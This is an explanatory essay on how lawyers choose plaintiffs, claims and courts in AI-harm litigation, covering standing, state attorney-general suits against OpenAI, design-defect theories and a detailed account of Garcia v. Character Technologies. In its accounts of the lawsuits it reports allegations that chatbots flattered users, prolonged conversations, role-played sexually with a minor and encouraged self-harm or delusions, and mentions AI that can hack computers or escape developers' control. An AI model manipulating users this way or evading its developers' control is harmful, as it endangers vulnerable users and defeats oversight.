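A court can answer the questions ranked above only if someone brings a suit that raises them. Before filing, lawyers choose a plaintiff, a legal claim and a court, and each choice limits the others. For example, a family that has lost a child can sue for negligence almost anywhere, but a group worried about human extinction will have difficulty finding a court that will hear its case.

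### Standing and future catastrophe

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury or face an imminent one, and under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the defendant must have caused it. Parents whose son died after months of talking to a chatbot clearly have an injury, so the parties in their case argue about causation.

Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened is much harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court required a "certainly impending" injury and found that the feared interception depended on a chain of decisions officials might never make. It also held that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid the surveillance. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged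 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages for the inaccurate reports because the bureau had sent those reports to businesses. It turned away the other 6,332 because the error had created only a risk of harm to them.

A court may hear a suit over a small risk. In 2006, the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying chemical that gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get the disease. Many AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe far higher. The larger obstacles to a suit over that risk are that their figures are personal judgments and that the outcome depends on what developers, users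 and governments do later, much as in *Clapper*. A judge may also think that Congress should deal with a danger that everyone shares equally.

State courts set their own rules on standing, which helps explain where four nonprofits filed the most ambitious AI suit so far. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing more advanced models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the threat. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization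 can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. A year later, the US Supreme Court said in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* that a group can't create its own standing in federal court by spending money, so the nonprofits would probably have lost there at the outset.

Standing only entitles the nonprofits to a hearing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they are challenging: automating AI research, developing general or superhuman AI, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The hacking claim is the strongest because it concerns events that have already happened to identifiable victims. For the other claims, the groups rely heavily on executives' statements,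 such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. Such statements are useful evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but they don't prove that a particular practice breaks California law. A judge could rule on the hacking claim and avoid the rest.

### Users, bystanders, competitors and founders

Lawyers choosing among injured users look for a plaintiff whose injury has no obvious cause other than the product. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after using ChatGPT. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. Defendants will search for other causes. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead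 Of Trials* reported that in September 2026, before a new round of trials over social media's effects on teenagers, the two sides argued about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes.

Bystanders have an advantage over users because they never accepted a product's terms of service, which may require arbitration. But they have more trouble showing that the developer owed them a duty. One murder-suicide led to suits on behalf of both a user and a bystander. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI called this forum shopping, meaning a search for the friendliest court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked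 murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, because a design that encouraged self-harm might not be the same as one that encouraged harm to others. Although the mother is the more sympathetic victim, her estate has a harder argument to make about duty than her son's does.

A bystander who can point to a specific threat may get a court's help before anyone is hurt. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in immediate danger from an ex-boyfriend who had used ChatGPT to plan threats. Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the judge acted in less than one business day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI, which had already suspended the account, had to give her lawyers the chat logs. The injury she feared was also in the future, but it involved one known man and one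 known victim, and a simple order could reduce the danger.

Competitors have the money and motive to sue, but usually over their own business losses. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used them (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A win for xAI would have settled almost nothing about safety. Business law can also work against safety groups. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, which challenges an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow development as illegal.

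Musk's own suit against OpenAI was over whether a company that began as a charity may become a business, a question no injured user could raise. The state attorney general normally enforces a charity's purpose. Donors usually can't, because they have given the money away. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars, argued that its leaders had won his support by promising to keep it a nonprofit. In March 2025, the judge offered an early trial but refused to block the restructuring in the meantime, calling it a toss-up whether the parties' emails had created an enforceable commitment. OpenAI answered that Musk had waited too long to sue and wanted to hold back a rival.

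The case went to trial in spring 2026, but it had not undone the restructuring by November, when the four nonprofits sued the foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group. The trial produced evidence that other plaintiffs could use. Florida's complaint quotes the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that a former director, Tasha McCauley, testified to a "toxic culture of lying". A founder has access to facts that outsiders lack, but if the founder also runs a competitor, the defense can easily attack the motive for suing.

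### State attorneys general

An attorney general can often sue without showing that a particular person was injured, because state law lets the office enforce consumer protection rules in the public interest. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in rural Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (conduct that harms a community's health or safety). Florida seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer law.

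Florida also brought extinction into an ordinary product claim. Under one version of the design-defect test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders have named human extinction as a possible result of their technology, and that this danger outweighs any benefit of ChatGPT. The state then turns to "more immediate" dangers, such as advice on self-harm and violence. These will probably matter more to the outcome, because a jury can examine deaths that have occurred, but nobody can easily say how much a chatbot released in 2026 added to the chance of extinction.

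On 28 September, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) also lists narrower requests, including that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The narrower orders would fit the statute much better. As Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out, the law Florida invokes makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but it had announced the pause three days before Florida filed the motion.

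Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The same lawyers helped bring the complaints, which contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), but each state filed separately. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Separate suits cost more, but they give the states eight chances to win the first ruling. If Idaho lost in its highest court, the decision would not bind a judge in Arizona, and the other seven states could cite the decision if Idaho won.

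### Why lawyers plead defective design

Lawyers in these cases mostly argue that OpenAI built a defective product, rather than that ChatGPT produced harmful words, because a claim about words invites defenses from Section 230 and the First Amendment. They borrowed this approach from the social media cases. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, explains that judges in those cases separated claims about what users had posted, which Section 230 bars, from claims about the platforms' own design and warnings. A design claim also entitles the plaintiff to evidence about what the company tested, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.

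The March 2026 verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico were the first major jury tests of this approach. The Los Angeles jury awarded a young user millions of dollars from Meta and Google's YouTube. On 9 June, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what appeared on it, and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to impose liability for activities that Section 230 protects. The judge also held that *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned platforms' editorial choices, did not decide whether the First Amendment protects design features. Meta expects to win on appeal.

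New Mexico's case against Meta led to a larger sum. The jury found 75,000 violations, and at the state's maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. In August, the judge added a $567 million order to repair the public nuisance. That month Meta also settled a federal case with a group of other states. The two sides had negotiated for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). They asked the federal judge to make the agreement, which includes changes to Meta's conduct, an enforceable order.

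The line between design and content is less clear than the Los Angeles ruling suggests. Infinite scroll harms people only in combination with what they see, since nobody would get hooked on an endless feed of blank pages. An appeals court could accept this point and still hold Meta responsible for its part in the harm, or it could decide that the plaintiff's claim was about content.

A chatbot company can't easily blame other people's posts, but a chatbot's design is even harder to separate from its words, because its main function is to write. The first ChatGPT plaintiffs therefore point to particular features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter, and pressure to keep talking. These features explain emotional dependence well but have little to do with an AI agent that breaks into a computer, so a holding about them might not help a later victim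 of such an agent. Florida's complaint includes a broader theory, that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by following its own scientists' advice on testing. That theory would apply much more easily to a more capable system.

The choice of state law can determine whether the design approach works. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. A plaintiff who suffered delusions but no bodily harm would do better to sue under another state's law.

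### State or federal court

A defendant can usually move a state-law case from state to federal court if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but generally not if it is sued in its home state. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, which gives plaintiffs from other states a reason to file in California. A Florida pastor did so in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice had led him to delay care until he suffered a blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

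Plaintiffs often prefer state court for practical reasons. Nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case in California, while a federal jury normally must be unanimous. Federal judges also require more factual detail in a complaint before they let a case continue. More importantly, only state courts can settle what their state's law means, so a group that wants a lasting rule on a developer's duty of care is better off starting there. The choice matters less for free speech questions, because the US Supreme Court can review them from either system.

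Florida and OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 fighting over which court would hear the state's lawsuit. A state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI couldn't get into federal court by arguing that the parties came from different states. It needed a question of federal law, and pointed to one count, which accuses it of collecting young children's data in ways that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids. Florida had prepared for this argument in paragraph 30 of its complaint, which disclaims every federal claim and cites federal statutes only as evidence of what counts as unfair under Florida law. Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Paragraph 30 may have preserved Florida's choice of court, though OpenAI still gained more than two months.

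### Coordinating the ChatGPT cases in California

When many people sue over the same product, courts can put one judge in charge of all the cases. This is called multidistrict litigation in the federal system and a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP, in California. Crowell's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* notes that the social media plaintiffs have one of each, with state cases in Los Angeles and federal cases in Northern California. The judge often schedules a few bellwether trials, which are test cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

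The ChatGPT cases became JCCP 5431. In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked a court to coordinate eight suits, five of which involve deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four suits that accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding a suicide, and one that also alleges manslaughter. The suits are civil, but the plaintiffs cite criminal statutes because breaking a law meant to protect people can itself count as negligence.

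OpenAI supported coordination, but two of the plaintiffs opposed it: the father of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old, and First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate. Edelson, a law firm that specializes in suing technology companies, represents both. On 3 February 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination of twelve cases from four counties and recommended San Francisco as the site. He also paused the cases until a new judge took over, which stopped all disputes over whether the complaints stated valid claims.

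Because of that freeze, a plaintiff with a strong case might object to coordination. The Raines might have reached an early trial and the first important ruling on their own, but now their lawyers share the schedule, and perhaps the leading role, with other plaintiffs' lawyers. OpenAI gets one set of evidence requests and one judge to persuade, but it risks a bad ruling that affects every case at once. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination said it would avoid inconsistent rulings in a field with very few appeals decisions.

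Coordination also sends the appeals to one court. Murphy assigned them to the First Appellate District, the state appeals court in San Francisco. Its published opinions bind every trial judge in California unless another district's appeals court disagrees, so a single decision could set the rule for the state where most leading AI companies are based.

The February order settled none of the legal questions. In May, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) still listed product status, Section 230 and the First Amendment as open questions, as well as whether the usual test for defective design works for language models. On product status, OpenAI had described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". National Law Review expects appeals courts to reach these questions before 2030, which would be fast for a mass injury case but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

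### Germany and Canada

Plaintiffs in other countries have obtained clearer answers, though on an easier question. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterward. The airline refused to pay because the policy on another page of its website did not allow this. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of it less than another.

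In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in 2026. A clinic's chatbot had told users that the clinic's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court held the doctors responsible for the false claims regardless of what data the chatbot had used, and ordered them to stop making them. The plaintiff was a consumer organization. German law allows such organizations to sue over misleading advertising without finding an injured patient. A similar rule would help US groups that want to challenge a practice before anyone is hurt.

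DLA Piper sees the two decisions as signs that courts may come to hold companies almost strictly liable for what their chatbots say. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two disputes about ordinary businesses that misdescribed their own services. Neither court had to consider the liability of a developer whose model someone else had used. The Canadian ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. The German one could matter more, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases.

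Building precedent can cost more in foreign courts than in American ones. In Germany and much of Canada, the loser usually pays part of the winner's legal costs, and damages tend to be modest. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so an injured family can sue a large company without risking its savings on the company's legal fees.

### A mathematical model of choosing cases

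In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) ask which cases a strategic litigator should bring. In their model, a high court decides cases by a fixed rule. Lower courts see only the outcomes and have to infer from them how to decide new cases. The litigator knows the high court's rule and how lower courts learn. It tries to minimize the share of future disputes that lower courts decide differently from how it thinks they should.

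In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and a lower court copies the outcome of the nearest precedent. Suppose the line measures how much warning a developer had that its model was dangerous, from 0 (none) to 1 (certainty), and that future disputes are spread evenly along it. The high court finds developers liable from 0.6 upward. A safety group wants liability from 0.4 upward. The high court has decided two cases so far, one at 0.1 that the plaintiff lost and one at 0.9 that the plaintiff won. Lower courts therefore find liability from the midpoint, 0.5, upward, and the 10% of future disputes between 0.4 and 0.5 come out against the group's wishes.

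| Outcomes in the high court | Lower courts find liability from | Disputes decided against the group's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 0.1, win at 0.9 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Loss at 0.1, wins at 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Losses at 0.1 and 0.55, win at 0.9 | 0.725 | 32.5% |
| Losses at 0.1 and 0.55, wins at 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.575 | 17.5% |
| Win at 0.9 only | 0 | 40% |
| Loss at 0.45, win at 0.9 | 0.675 | 27.5% |

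If the group brings a strong case at 0.7, rather than a borderline one, it wins and the midpoint moves to (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.4. Lower courts then follow exactly the rule the group prefers, even though the high court would deny liability in every case between 0.4 and 0.6.

A badly chosen case can do permanent damage. If the group brings one at 0.55, it loses, and lower courts then require much more warning than before. A later win can undo only part of this, because the high court never finds liability below 0.6, so the line can't return below (0.55 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.575. Dutz and colleagues show more generally that choosing the best available case each time can lead to errors that planning ahead would have avoided. Sometimes any one case alone would make things worse, but several together would achieve the goal.

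A group can benefit from bringing a case it expects to lose, but only in particular circumstances. In the last two rows of the table, the only precedent at the start is the win at 0.9, so lower courts find liability in every dispute, including those where the developer had no warning. The group considers that too harsh. The only available case may be at 0.45, where the group thinks the plaintiff should win but knows the high court will disagree. Losing that case still reduces the share of unwanted outcomes from 40% to 27.5%, because it corrects lower courts in many cases below 0.4. A group that wanted developers to be liable in every case could never gain this way, because in this version of the model a loss can only change liability to no liability.

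When a case has many relevant facts, the litigator needs only two cases to teach lower courts any achievable rule, provided it can find cases with exactly the right facts. The rule can differ from the high court's but can't be opposed to it, and no existing precedent can have facts on which the two rules disagree. If the high court has changed its views and older precedents stand in the way, the litigator needs at most 2*d* + 1 cases, where *d* is the number of relevant facts. With ten facts, it would need up to 21 cases.

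Dutz and colleagues warn that such a simple model may not reveal anything about real US courts. Its biggest omission is the opinions that judges write. A court that finds a developer liable at 0.7 can announce that liability starts at 0.6, which removes the litigator's advantage. The model also leaves out the litigator's opponent, although AI companies choose which cases to appeal and which to settle, and OpenAI would be glad to let the high court hear the case at 0.55.

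The advice to begin with a clear win still holds despite these objections, and it matters more when there is an opponent. Some lawyers bring likely losers anyway, to attract publicity, obtain internal documents or persuade a legislature to act. Those can be good reasons, but a loss can set a precedent that later plaintiffs have to distinguish from their own cases. The suit to halt frontier AI carries this risk. A narrow dismissal for lack of standing would do little damage, but an appeals ruling that dangerous AI development is not a public nuisance could hurt a later plaintiff with much better evidence.

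### Who selects the cases

A small number of organizations choose most of the AI injury cases, and their funding affects what they choose. Two of them, Edelson and the Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021, are private law firms. Such firms usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of what the client recovers, often a third or more. They earn nothing if the client loses, so they need cases with large damages and a defendant that can pay. A death linked to ChatGPT can meet those requirements, but firms have no such reason to take a case about a near-miss that hurt nobody, even if it reveals a lot about how dangerous a model is.

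Nonprofits depend mainly on donations and grants, so they can take cases that will never pay. Tech Justice Law often shares the work with commercial firms. It brought the Habib case with the Social Media Victims Law Center, and it brought two other October suits, over alleged psychosis, with McKool Smith. In 2024, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought the first US wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, Character.AI. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, has advised lawyers in chatbot cases but has not represented the families. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) focuses on dangers from new technologies and has filed a friend-of-the-court brief in *xAI v. Bonta*.

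These groups don't need to win damages because donors fund them, but they are still bound by their clients' decisions. A lawyer has to let the client decide whether to settle, even if the case is ideal for an appeal. A group that sues in its own name, as the four nonprofits did in November, avoids this conflict but has to establish its own standing. If it wins a case in California that enforces an important public right, the court can order the defendant to pay its legal fees, so these suits depend slightly less on donors.

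States sue with public money and increasingly hire private lawyers. Florida's complaint names three lawyers from Keller Postman, and PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that at least six states had used outside firms against technology companies before the October suits. Outside firms give a small state the means to litigate against OpenAI. But if a firm's pay depends on the penalties it collects, it has little financial reason to hold out for limits on how OpenAI trains its models, and for advanced AI those limits would matter far more than the money.

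## A worked case: the Character.AI lawsuit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the wrongful-death suit over the chatbot app Character.AI, ran from October 2024 to January 2026. A trial judge issued one important ruling, and the parties settled before any appeals court could review it. Lawyers and journalists have often said the ruling decided more than it did.

### The death and the claims

The case never reached trial, so the facts below were not proven there. Judge Anne Conway took them from the complaint, as a judge must at that stage, in her *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which engaged in romantic and sexual role-play with him. He grew withdrawn and quit his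 basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. In February 2024, Sewell died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. The two left and started Character Technologies. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired them both. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that this left Character Technologies a shell, which helps explain why she also sued Google and the founders.

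Her lawyers pleaded several claims, each of which could succeed if others failed.

| Claim | What it offered the family | Result in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | No need to prove carelessness, and a focus on design instead of words | Survived, for defects in the app's design and warnings |
| Negligence | A fallback if the app was not a product | Survived |
| Negligence per se | A Florida law on sexual exploitation of minors online sets the standard of care | Survived |
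| Deceptive and unfair practices | A way to attack characters that insisted they were real people | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment | Recovery of subscription fees and the value of Sewell's data | Survived |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | A way to reach a company that did not distribute the app | Survived |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Damages for Garcia's own suffering | Dismissed |

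The distress claim failed because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and because the conduct was aimed at Sewell when his mother was not present. Some of the surviving claims were weak. Conway let the negligence per se claim continue after noting that neither side had done more than assert its position on whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity under the statute.

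The lawyers sued in a federal court in Florida, but federal courts do not have final authority on state law. Filing in a Florida state court would probably not have helped, since the companies could have moved the case to federal court. The realistic alternative was a California state court, where several plaintiffs later sued over ChatGPT.

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked Conway to dismiss the case. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarizes the company's arguments. The company compared the suit to failed ones over music, films and video games, and said that the First Amendment bars damages for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly leads to suicide. It also argued that product liability does not cover services or intangible ideas, and that it owed Sewell no legal duty.

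Conway received one outside brief before she ruled, which a University of Colorado law clinic wrote for the youth organizations Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. Grigic explains in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that the groups argued that a language model's output isn't speech because it lacks human intent, and that free-speech law should follow copyright law, which does not protect works without a human author. They also asked Conway not to decide the speech question until the parties had gathered evidence. Her ruling came closest to that last request, but she acknowledged the brief only in her opening paragraph and cited other authority for waiting, so it is unclear whether the groups persuaded her.

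### The ruling on speech

Conway first held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men the law barred from buying beer. This was a win for the company, because Garcia's lawyers had argued that it could not invoke anyone else's rights.

The company then had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway replied that the company had to explain how its product expressed ideas as those media do, and had not done so. She declined to decide the question in the company's favor at that stage of the case, saying she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." The company could have raised the defense again once there was evidence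 about how it trained and instructed its models.

Conway took her main reasoning from Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which does not bind lower courts. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owners' decision to exclude a viewpoint with an AI tool that determines on its own which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI was more like the AI tool. The comparison is loose, since Barrett was discussing the removal of other people's posts, while Character.AI writes new text in a style its developer chose. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticized the ruling but correctly described it as meaning that the answer to the title's question "might be no".

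Some headlines were less accurate. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reported a denial when the court had left the question open. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) also overstated the ruling, though the article's first sentence added "at least for now". Both headlines also misdescribed the company's argument, which relied on its users' rights, not a chatbot's. Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025) was more accurate, because the companies had failed to show, early in the case, that free speech barred the suit.

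### The ruling on products

Conway concluded that Character.AI "is a product" for the purposes of Garcia's product liability claims, so long as those claims concern defects in the app and not the "ideas or expressions within the app".

Commentators have read the ruling differently. National Law Review wrote that the court had determined that the chatbot was a product, because the allegations were about design features. Mondaq's article for defense lawyers said the question "remained open". Garcia's own lawyers were oddly cautious. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* says only that the app "may be treated as" a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* has the best short account, since it states both the court's conclusion and the condition attached to it.

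Mondaq's reading doesn't fit Conway's words, but it is right that little was final. She could have changed her mind before judgment, and nobody had yet sorted the family's complaints into design and expression. She did give examples, treating the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as expression, and the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms as design.

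The mannerisms would have been hard to classify as design or content because they included stutters and sounds such as "Uhm", which a user encounters only as words on a screen. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A plaintiff could say that about almost any harmful content, so a later court will need a stricter test to keep the distinction meaningful. Age checks are an easier case because a company can add them without changing anything a chatbot writes.

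The authorities she cited also carried limited weight. The most useful was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. She also cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended that case before the court adopted it. She was not bound to follow either one. Another judge can now use her order in the same way, as support from a court that faced a similar question.

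### Duty and Google's liability

The order's negligence ruling has had less attention but may matter more for advanced AI. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company had a special relationship with Sewell, but Conway found that they had no legal authority for that argument. She relied instead on *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which Florida's highest court said that a duty of care arises whenever someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others. She concluded that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it.

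That reasoning doesn't depend on companionship, role-play or the user's age, so a plaintiff could apply it to the release of a model that helps people build weapons, if the developer foresaw the danger. It would be less useful against a developer that never released the model, because Conway thought the release created the risk.

Conway's rulings against Google also apply beyond chatbots. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and supplied the computing power Character.AI needed to run. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component. She also held that Google could have aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. She pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models as evidence of knowledge. Goldman objected in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*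 that a court at this stage can't consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problems after 2021. That is a good reason to treat the finding as provisional, but the same limit applies to any ruling on a motion to dismiss.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding terrorists who had used their services like anyone else. Conway treated the Character.AI case differently because Google had allegedly adapted its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. If other courts agreed, the few companies that supply computing power for the largest AI models would have reason to look more closely at what their customers build.

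### The attempt to appeal early

Character Technologies wanted an appeals court to decide the speech question right away, and Google wanted the same for the aiding-and-abetting question. They had no right to an immediate appeal, but a federal trial judge can permit one if an order depends on a debatable legal question whose answer could end the case sooner. The appeals court must then agree to hear it.

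After the ruling, outside groups that had not filed anything earlier tried to take part in the case. FIRE (2025) supported an immediate appeal and used *Zeran* as its main example of an early decision with lasting effects. It argued that Conway had overlooked the choices developers make in training a model and users make in prompting it. The comparison with *Zeran* is weak in one respect, because *Zeran* was an appeals court decision, while Conway's order bound nobody outside the lawsuit.

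The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported an appeal but took no position on who should win the case. It gave the explanation Conway had found missing. Developers select the training data, hire people to rate the model's answers, and write rules about what it should say. Users then add their own instructions, such as a request for a poem or a polite email to a noisy neighbor. The brief traced this to ELIZA, an early chatbot whose programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules that made it respond differently to "my mother" and "my father".

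This was the best argument anyone made for the company's position on speech, but it was awkward support for an immediate appeal. Such appeals suit questions that a higher court can answer without studying the evidence. The more the answer depends on how a particular developer trained and instructed its chatbot, the more sense it makes to gather that evidence before the appeal.

Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), wrote only about Google. They argued that the supposed customization amounted to a customer choosing from publicly available tools, and that Conway's reasoning would expose cloud, payment and messaging companies to lawsuits over what their customers do. Their argument about customization had some merit, but they overstated the risk of lawsuits, because a plaintiff must also show that the supplier actually knew of the wrongdoing, and few payment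 companies have studied the dangers of their customers' products.

Conway rejected all four requests to file amicus briefs, calling such briefs unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025). The family opposed an appeal, arguing that the speech questions might be important or influential but would do little to move the case forward (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025).

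On 15 July 2025 Conway denied permission to appeal immediately. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports her two reasons, that the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal and that the appeals court would have to examine the family's factual allegations. The first is persuasive for at least part of the case. A ruling that the output was speech would have hurt the claims over what the characters wrote, but the company would still have faced the claim over the lack of age checks. FIRE thought such a ruling might end the whole case, but it could do so only if every claim depended on the chatbot's words.

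### Settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled, and the court dismissed the case, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) in a later dispute over lawyers' fees. The terms are largely undisclosed. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character Technologies agreed at the same time to settle several suits over harm to underage users, including one over another teenager's suicide.

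The settlement left causation, the most difficult factual question, unresolved. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many factors influence a suicide, so each family has to prove causation separately. At a trial, the defense could have cited the therapist's diagnosis and belief that social media was to blame. Garcia's lawyers could have answered that the therapist did not know about the app. No jury heard either argument, and no court found that Character.AI was defective or caused Sewell's death.

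### How lawyers use the order now

The settlement left Conway's order in place, and lawyers still cite it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents the order as confirmation that courts are extending the design-based reasoning of the social media cases to AI. The order is one example of this, but a single trial judge's decision can't confirm a trend among courts.

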